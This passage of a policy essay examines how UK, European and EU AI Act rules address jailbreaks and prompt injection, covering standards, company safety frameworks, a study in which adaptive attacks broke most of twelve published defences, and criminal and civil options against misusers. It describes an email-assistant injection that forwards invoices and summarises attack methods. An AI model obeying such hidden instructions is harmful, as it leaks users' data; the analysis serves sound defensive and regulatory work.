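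Provision 2.2, the code's broadest demand, requires developers and operators to build systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks" and cope with breakdowns and unexpected inputs. Officials added it after the consultation because a few respondents proposed the wording.

Provision 2.2, like the first sentence of Article 15(5), looks absolute on its own but is milder in context. Provision 3.1.3 lets operators consider cost and their own risk tolerance when they choose controls, and provision 3.2 sets out what to do about threats that a developer can't resolve. A firm following the code would therefore have to take attacks seriously in its design, but would not have to guarantee that none succeeds.

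Many of the other requirements are easier to check. An auditor can find out in an afternoon whether a company has published a vulnerability policy or keeps logs. These measures affect how soon the company hears about a prompt injection and whether it can reconstruct what happened, but they don't stop the injection from working.

### From a British code to a European standard

ETSI published the British text as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. The specification expands the 13 principles into what ETSI counts as 72 "trackable" ones. National standards bodies could comment and vote on a European version from 8 September to 8 December. They approved it, and ETSI published it in December as EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

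National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any of their own that conflicted with it. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), took effect on 31 December 2025, 23 days after the European approval. So a document that British officials wrote became a national standard in an EU country within a year.

EN 304 223 is a European standard, but it isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act. The Estonian catalogue doesn't link it to any directive or regulation. The standards meant to support the Act come from two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request. A provider that follows EN 304 223 can cite it as evidence of good practice but isn't presumed to comply with Article 15.

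The code became a standard in just over ten months, which is fast, but the text changed very little. The "withstand" provision is the same in both. The main additions to the European text are an explanation that its developers may be "providers" under the AI Act and its operators "deployers", and a broader definition of an operator that includes firms that maintain a system.

In its response to the consultation, the UK government wrote that it had strengthened provision 3.4, on continuous monitoring, from a "should" to a "shall". The published UK government code and the European standard both still use "should", apparently by mistake.

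There is better evidence that standards bodies can add new documents quickly. Cadzow (2025), who chairs ETSI's committee on securing AI, counted 16 publications in the committee's first 18 months. In January 2026, ETSI (2026) announced another report applying the standard to generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary. The report's stated subjects include deepfakes, misinformation and confidentiality, but not jailbreaks.

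### An email assistant under the two texts

Suppose an accountancy firm buys an AI assistant that reads its staff's email, looks up files and sends replies. An attacker sends the firm an email with hidden instructions to forward recent invoices to an outside address. Both texts name this kind of attack, "indirect prompt injection", in their introductions as one of the risks that set AI apart from ordinary software, but neither mentions it in its requirements.

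The company that made the assistant and the one that trained the underlying model are both developers. The accountancy firm is the operator and its staff are end-users. The British code and EN 304 223 contain the same provisions for each of these roles, apart from the numbering and small changes of wording.

| Stage | Developer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Build the assistant to withstand attacks; check and clean inputs; manage the risk from functions the product doesn't need | Choose controls for the risks it finds, considering cost and its own risk tolerance |
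| Permissions | Give access to mail and files only as far as the assistant's work requires | The same, for the systems it connects |
| Attacks nobody can yet prevent | Tell the operator about them | Assess its own exposure and tell its staff |
| Testing | Test before release; should also check that outputs don't give users unintended influence over the system | Test before use, with the developer's support; should use independent security testers |
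| After launch | Supply patches where possible, with a fallback plan where not | Deliver the patches, keep logs and have a tested incident plan; should analyse the logs for anomalies |

The rule on permissions could do most to limit the damage. If the firm only needs the assistant to draft replies for a person to send, the assistant does not need permission to send mail. The model might still follow the hidden instructions, but the invoices would not be sent unless somebody approved the message. But if the firm bought the assistant to answer routine mail on its own, the permission is "required for functionality" and both texts allow it.

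The duty to pass on unresolved threats helps with a problem under the AI Act, which may make a toolmaker answerable for a weakness in a model it did not train. Under this duty, an operator can at least expect the developer to tell it about the weakness. Staff should then get a detailed description of the risk and advice on what to do. The two texts distribute knowledge of the risk well, but they can leave the risk with the people least able to reduce it. For example, an accountant who learns that the assistant may obey instructions hidden in emails can do little except read its outgoing mail, which removes much of the reason for having it.

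### Risk tiers and safety margins in the GPAI Code

The GPAI Code is far narrower. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to models with systemic risk, and its chairs assumed when drafting it that between 5 and 15 companies would have to meet its obligations. It concentrates on severe harm, and signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber attacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

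Under Measure 4.1, each company writes down how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the four listed risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the current model has not yet reached. The company also describes which safeguards it would need at each tier.

The developer then has to add a safety margin. Suppose, using invented figures, that it requires identity checks and extra filters for any model that succeeds in at least 60 of 100 simulated break-ins. If its staff believe that users with better tools could get another 10 successes out of the same model, a margin would lower the threshold to 50. The margin must also allow for the possibility that people will bypass, disable or subvert the safeguards, so a company can't treat a dangerous ability as harmless merely because the model has been trained to refuse.

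If the risk isn't acceptable, Measure 4.2 bars the company from going ahead. The company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

### Safeguards under adversarial pressure

Measure 5.1 is the provision that deals most directly with jailbreaks. Safeguards must be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the measure gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks (further training that strips out refusals) as examples of such pressure. Companies must also consider how they release the model, for instance whether people can download it. The measure lists eight kinds of safeguard as examples:

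- filtering the training data
- monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs
- training the model to refuse certain requests or answer them unhelpfully
- releasing the model in stages, for instance to vetted users first
- giving other organisations tools to reduce the risk
- techniques that give strong quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour
- measures for AI agents, such as ways to identify models and monitor incidents
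- newer methods, such as making a model's reasoning easier to inspect

A company doesn't have to use all eight safeguards, and they fail in different ways. A jailbreak can get past refusal training, but it can't easily extract knowledge that the developer filtered out of the training data. Stolen credentials defeat user vetting but have no effect on an output filter. The list therefore gives companies a reason to combine safeguards, though the measure doesn't require it.

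The chapter is stricter about testing than the AI Act, which left open whether the testers of the CV-ranking system had to adapt their attack to its filter. Under Appendix 3.3, signatories must test their safeguards under adversarial pressure with techniques that are at least state of the art, so trying only last year's jailbreaks would probably not be enough. They must also consider whether anyone has already got round the safeguards and how likely the safeguards are to become less effective.

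The results go into a model report, which the company must give the EU's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. The Office can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. It must also describe every safety measure, including how each one satisfies Measure 5.1 and what its limitations are. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs, so that officials can see some of the evidence behind the scores.

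For its most capable models, a company must normally update the report every six months. It must also update the report when it has reason to think its justification no longer holds, and a newly discovered universal jailbreak might well be such a reason. A statute could require such reports too. Either way, a company that must state its safeguards' limitations has less reason to pretend they have none, which is useful because no complete defences exist.

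### What companies have promised

Joint pledges are shorter and vaguer than either code. The White House commitments of July 2023 applied to models more powerful than any then released. The companies promised to test the security of these models before release, partly through independent experts, and to check for misuse in areas such as biology and cyber security. They also promised to share information about attempts to circumvent safeguards and to make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities.

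The G7 countries published a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023 through their Hiroshima process, a series of talks on advanced AI. Its 11 actions include testing systems before release, for example by red teaming. After release, developers should look for and address vulnerabilities and, where appropriate, patterns of misuse. They should also report publicly on their systems' limitations and unsuitable uses.

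The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were the first of these pledges to include risk thresholds. Each signatory agreed to publish a framework stating when a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. In assessing its models, it would consider how well the safeguards reduced the risk from foreseeable misuse. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below the threshold.

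Some companies already had such frameworks. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 graded models from "low" to "critical" on four kinds of risk and allowed release only if the grade was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. The reliability of that grade depended on how well the safeguards were tested. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required protection against "persistent attempts to misuse" dangerous capabilities before the company would release a model that had them. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 defined "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company added protections. All three companies have since revised their frameworks, which they could do without outside approval.

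These documents are the best evidence that voluntary practice can prepare the way for firmer rules. EN 304 223 lists the G7 code and OpenAI's 2023 framework among the references for its principle on secure design. The GPAI Code calls for every signatory to have a framework with risk tiers, much as the Seoul commitments called for thresholds. California's SB 53 then legally required the largest developers to publish and follow a framework. Companies had been writing such frameworks for two years, so legislators had existing examples to work from.

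### Wording that sets no level

Critics point out that none of these texts sets an acceptable success rate for attacks. Two accountancy firms could buy the same email assistant, and one might require staff to confirm every message while the other lets the assistant send messages without confirmation. If each firm had weighed the cost against its own tolerance for risk, both could say they followed the British code.

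The GPAI Code's requirement that safeguards be "sufficiently robust" has a similar weakness. Safeguards are sufficient if they keep the risk acceptable, and the company decides what is acceptable by criteria it wrote itself. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that the existing requirements leave companies considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, so officials have trouble comparing results across companies. This also matters for companies that have not signed the Code, because the Commission uses it when assessing their compliance too.

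Supporters can answer that a number chosen too early soon becomes outdated. The AI Act itself presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. In July 2025, the chapter's chairs warned that hundreds of models might exceed that threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to update it. A flexible phrase such as "state of the art" avoids this problem, and the chapter defines it strictly, as the forefront of research and technology beyond what companies already accept as best practice.

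That answer is incomplete, because the same chapter sets a level for a different kind of attack. Companies must protect their models' weights from theft by outsiders. According to the glossary, they must plan, at a minimum, for a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. The drafters could have described a jailbreaker's skill, time and budget in the same way, without fixing a success rate. They left that description to each company, although Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to match the abilities of relevant misusers when they measure what a model can do.

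Officials can also clarify a code after publication without going back to a legislature. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), published 15 months after the Code itself, explained how to interpret the commitment on who is responsible for risk inside a company and added a detailed checklist. The chairs had suggested regular reviews about every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. This is quicker than amending a statute but slower than an attacker, who can revise a jailbreak in a day.

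### Industry's part in the drafting

The experts who know the attacks often work for the companies that will have to follow the rules. The UK government reports that 68% of responses to its consultation came from organisations, including many trade bodies. It chose ETSI partly because industry has "a key role" there. The 80% support it cites for its approach is a share of the 116 people and organisations that chose to answer that question, so it is weak evidence of wider public opinion. A minority wanted the requirements to be compulsory at once, but the government declined.

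Industry's influence is hard to separate from ordinary technical advice. After some respondents called the draft's testing provisions too prescriptive, officials reduced four of them to two. The remaining text requires operators to test and recommends independent testers, but doesn't specify what the tests should involve. The objection was reasonable, because there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. Even so, the change weakened the code on the subject where a company's own account of its defences most needs checking.

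Other changes strengthened the code, even though organisations dominated the consultation. Respondents persuaded officials to turn two recommendations into requirements, one on cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints that show whether someone has tampered with a model's files) and one on guidance to users about a system's limitations. The "withstand" provision, the most demanding in the code, also came from respondents.

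Independent drafters wrote the GPAI Code, but its glossary defines "best practice" as whatever model providers accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. If they all settled for a poor filter, it could count as best practice. The chapter's recitals guard against this to some extent by saying that companies will often need to adopt at least the state of the art. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that the Office still enforces the code using definitions that come partly from the companies, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies disclose such choices without dictating them. This would keep much of a code's flexibility and let outsiders see when two companies mean different things by calling a model safe.

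## The case that the rules ask for more than defences can deliver

Martino Lena's proposed disclosures would show outsiders how a company tested its safeguards, but they would not make the safeguards work. Many researchers who study attacks on machine learning doubt that anyone can yet build a safeguard that holds against a determined attacker. Some lawyers add that a duty to be resilient cannot create a defence that does not exist. A provider under such a duty will install the defences it can get, test them in whatever way the rules accept and declare that it complies. Its customers may then trust the product with more than they would without the certification.

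### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The technical half of this argument rests largely on one experiment. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

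The developers' own tests had been much easier. Many had replayed a fixed set of attack texts that had worked on older models, or run a general-purpose attack program with little computing power. Neither kind of test is tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks and gave the attacker plenty of computing power. They also assumed, as security engineers have since the nineteenth century, that the attacker knows how the defence works.

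They drew on four families of attack:

- Gradient-based attacks are the white-box kind, calculated from a model's parameters. These are still unreliable against language models, and the researchers used them on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second model to write attacks by rewarding the ones that come closest to working.
- Search has a language model produce variations on the best earlier attempts, with up to 800 tries per target.
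- Human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

The defences also fall into four types. The table gives the success rate of the automated attacks on each.

| Type of defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions telling the model what to trust or refuse | Spotlighting, above 95%<br>Prompt Sandwiching, above 95%<br>RPO, 98% |
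| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, 100%<br>StruQ, 100%<br>MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| Filtering | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | Protect AI, 90%<br>PromptGuard, 94%<br>PIGuard, 71%<br>Model Armor, 90% |
| Secret checks | Runs a hidden test that an attack should disturb | Data Sentinel, bypassed in every case<br>MELON, 95% |

The benchmarks differ, so the figures cannot be used to rank the defences. A fixed test can greatly understate how often attacks succeed. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on the same benchmark where the adaptive attack reached 96%.

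Each type of defence failed for a different reason. Extra instructions made no measurable difference to which attacks worked. Training taught the models to resist the examples they had seen but not new ones. The same happened with image classifiers, where only training that generates new attacks as it goes has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack it generates. The filters missed texts that looked like routine office notes, and a filter strict enough to catch those would also block a lot of legitimate mail. MELON relies on the attacker not knowing about its hidden test, but search succeeded 76% of the time even without that knowledge.

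### Attempts, access and lost usefulness

These numbers don't directly measure the risk to a company using such a defence. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, people broke all 29 and the program broke 69%. But a scenario counted as broken by people if any one participant broke it. The best of the three people who tried all 29 broke 75%.

Success rates are much lower when each submission is counted separately. On one Gemini model, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. A reduction of that size would matter against casual attackers, but these rates are unreliable. In another challenge, the success rate was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A filter can hardly make an attack easier, so the increase was probably due to differences in who was trying and how often.

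The automated attackers also had unusually good information. The search program had each filter's estimate of how likely a text was to be malicious, and the reinforcement-learning attacker received the part of each paper describing the defence. A criminal who emails an accountancy firm has neither. However, the criminal can buy the same assistant and practise on it, which need not take long. Where search succeeded, the median number of tries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence.

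Some combinations did better than others. PIGuard lowered the attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%. Few firms would buy an assistant with that loss of usefulness when most attacks still succeeded. GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack than the other models, with success rates between 47% and 81% depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget would have raised those rates too, but they did not show it.

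The experiment also left out one family of defences because the attacks would nearly always have failed against them. In a "plan-then-execute" design, the agent decides which actions it will take before it reads any outside text, so instructions hidden in an email cannot add a new action. This suits only some tasks, because an assistant can plan to fetch a file and summarise it but can't plan its reply to a request it has not read. The experiment found no defence that reliably stopped adaptive attackers while leaving a general-purpose assistant free to act on what it reads, which is a narrower finding than "no defence works".

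### What the impossibility proofs assume

Better engineering might still close that gap. Several groups of theorists have proved that some kinds of defence can never be complete, but each proof depends on assumptions about the model and the attacker.

Yotam Wolf and colleagues studied training in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Training lowers the weight of the bad source but may not reduce it to zero. By Bayes' rule, a prompt then changes the odds that the model's output will come from the bad source:

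odds after the prompt = odds before × (probability of the prompt under the bad source ÷ its probability under the good source)

Suppose training has reduced the odds of bad behaviour to one in a million, and each sentence in a prompt is twice as likely under the bad source as under the good one. Twenty such sentences multiply the odds by 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, which makes them roughly even. After 30 sentences, the odds are about a thousand to one in favour.

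The proof assumes that the two sources are distinguishable in this way and that the attacker can make the prompt long enough. It doesn't apply to behaviour that training has removed entirely. It also shows only that a suitable prompt exists, not that an attacker can find it easily.

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), David Glukhov and colleagues proved that no program can decide for every possible model output whether its meaning is permissible. The output may itself be a computer program, and no general method can work out what every program will do. A filter can get round this by blocking whatever it can't interpret, but that makes the model somewhat less useful to honest users. They also pointed out that a user can split a forbidden task into permissible pieces and assemble the answers, which is harder to prevent. Much of the Bangui operation reached the model as separate requests that seemed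 permissible.

Sarah Ball and colleagues, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), studied filters that use less computing power than the model they protect. Commercial filters usually do, because a filter as large as the model would roughly double the cost of each answer. The paper proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models an attacker can disguise a harmful request so that no such filter can distinguish it from a harmless one, although the model can still understand it. The result doesn't cover a filter with as much computing power as the model.

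Together, these proofs rule out certain guarantees that cover every input. They don't establish how much money or effort a successful attack takes, and an attack that takes more is less of a threat. They also don't apply to limits on what a system can do, such as restrictions on an email assistant's permissions.

### Terms that Article 15 leaves open

The legal half of the argument is that a provider can't tell from the AI Act what it has to deliver. Article 15(5) lists attacks that a provider must address and then adds "model flaws". Programmers usually use "flaw" for a coding mistake, but the listed attacks exploit models that work as their developers built them. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading "model flaws" as flaws that let someone exploit weaknesses specific to AI. That reading fits the rest of Article 15(5) but comes close to defining a flaw as whatever an attacker can use.

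The required level of protection is also unclear. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity for high-risk systems and an "adequate" level for models with systemic risk. The difference is probably an accident of drafting, since a recital uses both words in the same sentence and the French, German, Italian and Spanish versions each use a single word for both. In English, though, "adequate" might suggest a lower minimum, which would make some sense for models with so many uses that nobody can foresee all the attacks.

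The duty to perform "consistently" throughout a system's "lifecycle" poses a more serious difficulty, because the Act defines neither word. Nolte and colleagues note that engineers often measure consistency by how much a score varies over time. By that measure, a system that attackers always defeat is perfectly consistent. A system that resists nearly all attacks in January may resist few in June because someone has published a new jailbreak, even if the provider has changed nothing. The Act does not make clear whether that provider has broken its duty.

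Because the Act regulates whole systems rather than the models that most researchers test, Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider must assess each component separately and work out the system's overall performance from the results. The experiment on the 12 defences shows how hard this is. Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, but on Llama 3.3 only from 100% to 99%, so a provider could infer little about its performance on one model from its performance on the other.

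In *Three challenges to secure AI systems in the context of AI regulations* (2024), Ronan Hamon and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describe three engineering challenges: the diversity and complexity of AI technologies, assessing risks specific to AI, and designing systems that are secure from the start. They found that the field lacked established cybersecurity practices tailored to AI systems. This weakens the Act's use of the state of the art as a standard, because providers can't be held to best practices that the field hasn't agreed on.

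### One standard for every product

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, doubt that general standards can, because robustness depends on which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances the system must withstand, and a provider has to specify both.

They compare two studies of programs that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers used six kinds of adversarial attack to test a program that looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides. In the other, researchers trained a program to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital, then tested it on American X-rays. Both studies used the same broad type of model and measured robustness by how well the program still separated sick patients from healthy ones. But the first measured robustness to attacks and the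 second measured robustness to a change of population, so a good result on one test gives no information about the other.

The Joint Research Centre has advised that the standards should consist mainly of a few requirements that apply to all AI systems, but it also expects these to be clear and prescriptive enough for particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues call this combination "hardly feasible" and warn that very general standards leave so much to interpretation that providers may comply only superficially. Their alternative is a layered system, in which general standards lead to detailed ones for each field and a public repository lets providers propose new tests between revisions.

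This would help the provider of a kidney-cancer program choose its tests, but it would not give the provider a defence that passes them. Their criticism is therefore about guidance that someone could write, whereas the criticism from adversarial machine learning is about technology that may not exist.

### Late standards and a later deadline

In May 2023, CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request to write the AI Act's standards by 30 April 2025, but they missed the deadline. By late 2025, according to Tamponi and colleagues, the standards were due in early 2026. CEN and CENELEC (2025) then adopted an exceptional measure to save time. If national members voted for a draft when it was put to them for voting and comment, the two bodies could publish it without the usual final vote. Any comments would have to wait for the next version, so known weaknesses are more likely to remain in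 the first edition.

The measure was not enough, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties on most high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline. It moved the date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley identifies the late standards as the main reason for the delay for stand-alone systems.

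Cooley also points out that a provider can keep selling a type of system after the deadline without meeting the new duties if it lawfully sold at least one unit beforehand and does not significantly change the design. This is a convenience under most product rules, but for resistance to attack it creates an odd incentive to keep an old design while attackers improve, because a major redesign to strengthen its defences could trigger the full duties.

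The standards most relevant to attacks have reached very different stages:

| Standard | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft open for comment until 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft open for comment until 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began on 4 August 2026 |

The consultation dates come from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), and Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the quality management standard as published. The robustness project is the furthest behind. The German standards body registered a joint project on accuracy and robustness in September 2025, as Part 2 of a larger framework. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists Part 2 as a document on transparency, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows robustness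 as a new Part 5. Less than 16 months remain to draft, consult on and publish Part 5 before the duties apply. The Commission must then accept it before it gives anyone a presumption of compliance.

Outsiders have had trouble following this work. Tamponi and colleagues note that copyright restricts access even to finished standards. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

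The cybersecurity draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), addresses some of the earlier complaints. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which Article 15 does not mention, and has a section on threats to generative models. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control model flaws. Other clauses cover adversarial testing, what testers should assume an attacker knows, and the criteria for passing.

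But the drafters concede the researchers' main point. They write that it "is not possible to eliminate all cybersecurity risks" and that the document offers no guarantee against all attacks. If a provider can't reasonably obtain a particular technique, it may use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. This is sensible where techniques are immature, but it also means that two providers could follow the standard and end up with very different protection.

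### Certificates and trust

Federica Casarosa, a legal scholar, anticipated part of this problem before the Act was final. In *The risk of unreliable standards* (2024), she argued that certification will not earn users' trust if the standards behind it are thin, opaque and out of date. She was particularly concerned about common specifications, which the Commission can adopt if harmonised standards are missing, because the Act set no timetable for revising them. A certificate based on known attacks could remain valid after newer attacks had made it meaningless.

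Article 15 covers adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks, which both happen after training. Casarosa therefore overstated her case when she wrote that it deals only with the training of a model and not with attacks on a system in use. Her argument about updates doesn't depend on that claim. The experiment on the 12 defences strengthens her argument, because the attacks often succeeded within a hundred tries.

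The Digital Omnibus has since added another way to get a certificate. Under the new Article 42(3), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), some high-risk systems count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they satisfy conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. This saves providers from proving the same thing twice. But conventional product security consists largely of measures such as secure updates and access control, which do little to stop a model from following instructions in an email.

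The Cyber Resilience Act tries to guard against this. One of its conditions is that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The manufacturer therefore still has to work out what that level is. The first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act appeared only on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

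### Acceptable risk instead of invulnerability

Defenders of the AI Act reply that it does not require a perfect defence. Articles 8 and 9 require measures in line with the state of the art and an acceptable residual risk. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 the same way, because nobody can foresee every attack and attackers keep adapting to defences. They also note that systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults but only "resilient" against attacks. They think lawmakers may have set the lower standard for attacks because providers have less control over attackers.

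The law therefore does not require the impossible. The proofs about filtering and training are also compatible with such a rule, because they show only that complete protection is impossible.

The reply is weaker against the charge of false security. A provider has to estimate a risk before judging whether it is acceptable, and a weak test gives a bad estimate. Suppose an assistant receives 500 malicious emails a year. At the 2% attack success rate reported by MetaSecAlign's developers, its provider would expect 10 successful attacks. At the 96% rate that an adaptive attacker achieved, there would be 480. The provider could accept the lower figure in good faith and document it properly, yet underestimate the number of successful attacks by a factor of 48. Nasr and colleagues add that even a good test can't prove a defence robust, because failing to break a defence doesn't show that it can't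 be broken.

Bridge builders also work with acceptable risk, but they can learn a good deal about future failures from past ones because the wind doesn't adapt to a bridge's design. AI providers can learn much less from past failures, since an attacker can read the design of a defence and change methods. Following the state of the art doesn't solve this, because if the best available defences fail against adaptive attacks, a provider can use all of them and still have a dangerous product.

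In that situation, the duty to keep risk acceptable requires more than the duty to use good defences. A provider could remove the assistant's permission to send mail, have a person approve payments, or use a design that fixes the agent's actions in advance. These measures are all available today, but each makes the product less useful. Some products would lose too much usefulness, and a provider that applied Article 9 honestly would have to keep them out of high-risk uses until better defences existed.

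## The case for acting against misusers and harmful uses

Keeping a product with weak safeguards off the market does not stop an attacker who can use another company's model. The builders of the virus-research platform got round Claude's refusals this way. Supporters of acting against misusers conclude that rules about safeguards mainly affect which model an attacker chooses. They want the law to target the people who exploit AI and the harms they cause, which are the same whichever model they use.

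This approach also avoids the problem of measuring robustness. A court trying a fraudster needs evidence of what the defendant did and intended, not of how often a model resists jailbreaks, and courts have long experience of weighing such evidence. Honest users also lose less, since no filter blocks their requests because somebody else might misuse the answer.

### Criminal offences

Much of what misusers do with AI is already a crime, such as romance fraud, which is illegal whether a person or an AI writes the messages. Legislators need new offences mainly for harms that older laws do not cover. For example, Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence in England and Wales to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, even if the creator never shows it to anyone.

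Tricking a model is a harder case because computer misuse laws are mostly about access. Under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to make a computer perform a function in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. This fits an attacker who emails an accountancy firm's AI assistant hidden instructions to forward invoices, because the attacker makes the firm's computer act and obtains its data without permission. It should not matter that the instructions were in English rather than code.

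The offence of unauthorised access fits a jailbreaker badly, because a paying customer has permission to use the model and a jailbreak usually produces newly written text, not somebody else's files. American law has a similar difficulty. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. A jailbreaker could argue the same, but the court left open whether a contract, as well as a technical barrier, can put part of a system off limits, so a prosecutor might still rely on a developer's terms of use.

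Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues pointed out in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) that American courts disagreed about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so stealing or poisoning a model might be an offence in one part of the country but not in another. They expected the Supreme Court to read the law narrowly and thought this would be better for security, since a broad reading threatens researchers who attack systems to find their weaknesses. A new offence of deceiving an AI system would threaten them too unless it required harmful intent. For now, prosecutors can probably use computer misuse law against many prompt injections, but they will usually have to charge jailbreakers for what they did with the answers.

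Any prosecution also needs a suspect the police can identify and reach. The evidence will often be in logs that only the developer holds.

### Civil liability

Victims can sue as well, and a civil court requires less proof than a criminal one. But they have to find the misuser, and the misuser must have enough money to pay them. Public authorities sometimes bring civil cases too. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or stopped serving California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000.

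If the misuser can't pay, victims may turn to the developer. In a negligence claim, they would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and the developer could reply that a criminal's deliberate act caused the loss. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, weakens that defence. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and the developer remains liable for a defect even if a third party's act contributed to the damage. However, the directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, not money lost to a fraudster. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

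Liability can make a developer consider other people's losses without a legislator having to decide how robust a model should be. In the earlier invented example, a filter left its developer €6 million a year worse off but saved outsiders €30 million. If those outsiders could recover all their losses from the developer, the filter would be well worth buying. If they recovered less than €6 million, the developer would still be better off without it. Liability therefore works poorly where the harm is spread over many small losses that are hard to trace to one model, as in most fraud.

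### Identity checks and account monitoring

Prosecutions and lawsuits are easier if the supplier knows who its customer is. Under Microsoft's proposal, suppliers would also find out who ultimately controls an account, so a misuser couldn't hide behind a shell company. Countries would agree on when a supplier must look more closely at a customer, what it must verify and which records it must keep. Without a common minimum standard, misusers could sign up wherever the checks are weakest.

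Checking everybody would be expensive and intrusive, so Microsoft would check only buyers of large-scale computing power or high-risk capabilities. That could be useful against someone seeking help with a biological weapon. But the studio that ran fake dating personas on Claude didn't need large-scale computing power or high-risk capabilities, and most ordinary fraudsters don't either.

Account monitoring examines what customers do instead of who they are. It can detect patterns that no single conversation reveals, such as one customer running thousands of similar personas. But each developer sees only the traffic to its own models, so if a misuser divides a task between three companies, each sees only part of it. A banned user can also return under another name. And monitoring requires a company to scan its customers' private conversations, most of which are innocent.

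### The EU ban on intimate-image tools

Legislators can also ban a harmful use. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The main targets are "nudifiers", apps and websites that alter a photograph to make the person in it appear naked.

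The EU wrote this ban quickly. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), it was not in the Commission's November 2025 proposal. The member states added it to their negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament proposed an equivalent at the same time. The ban took effect about nine months later, whereas the Act's high-risk duties will take more than six years from proposal to application.

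The full text is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. A provider may not sell or supply a system in either of two cases:

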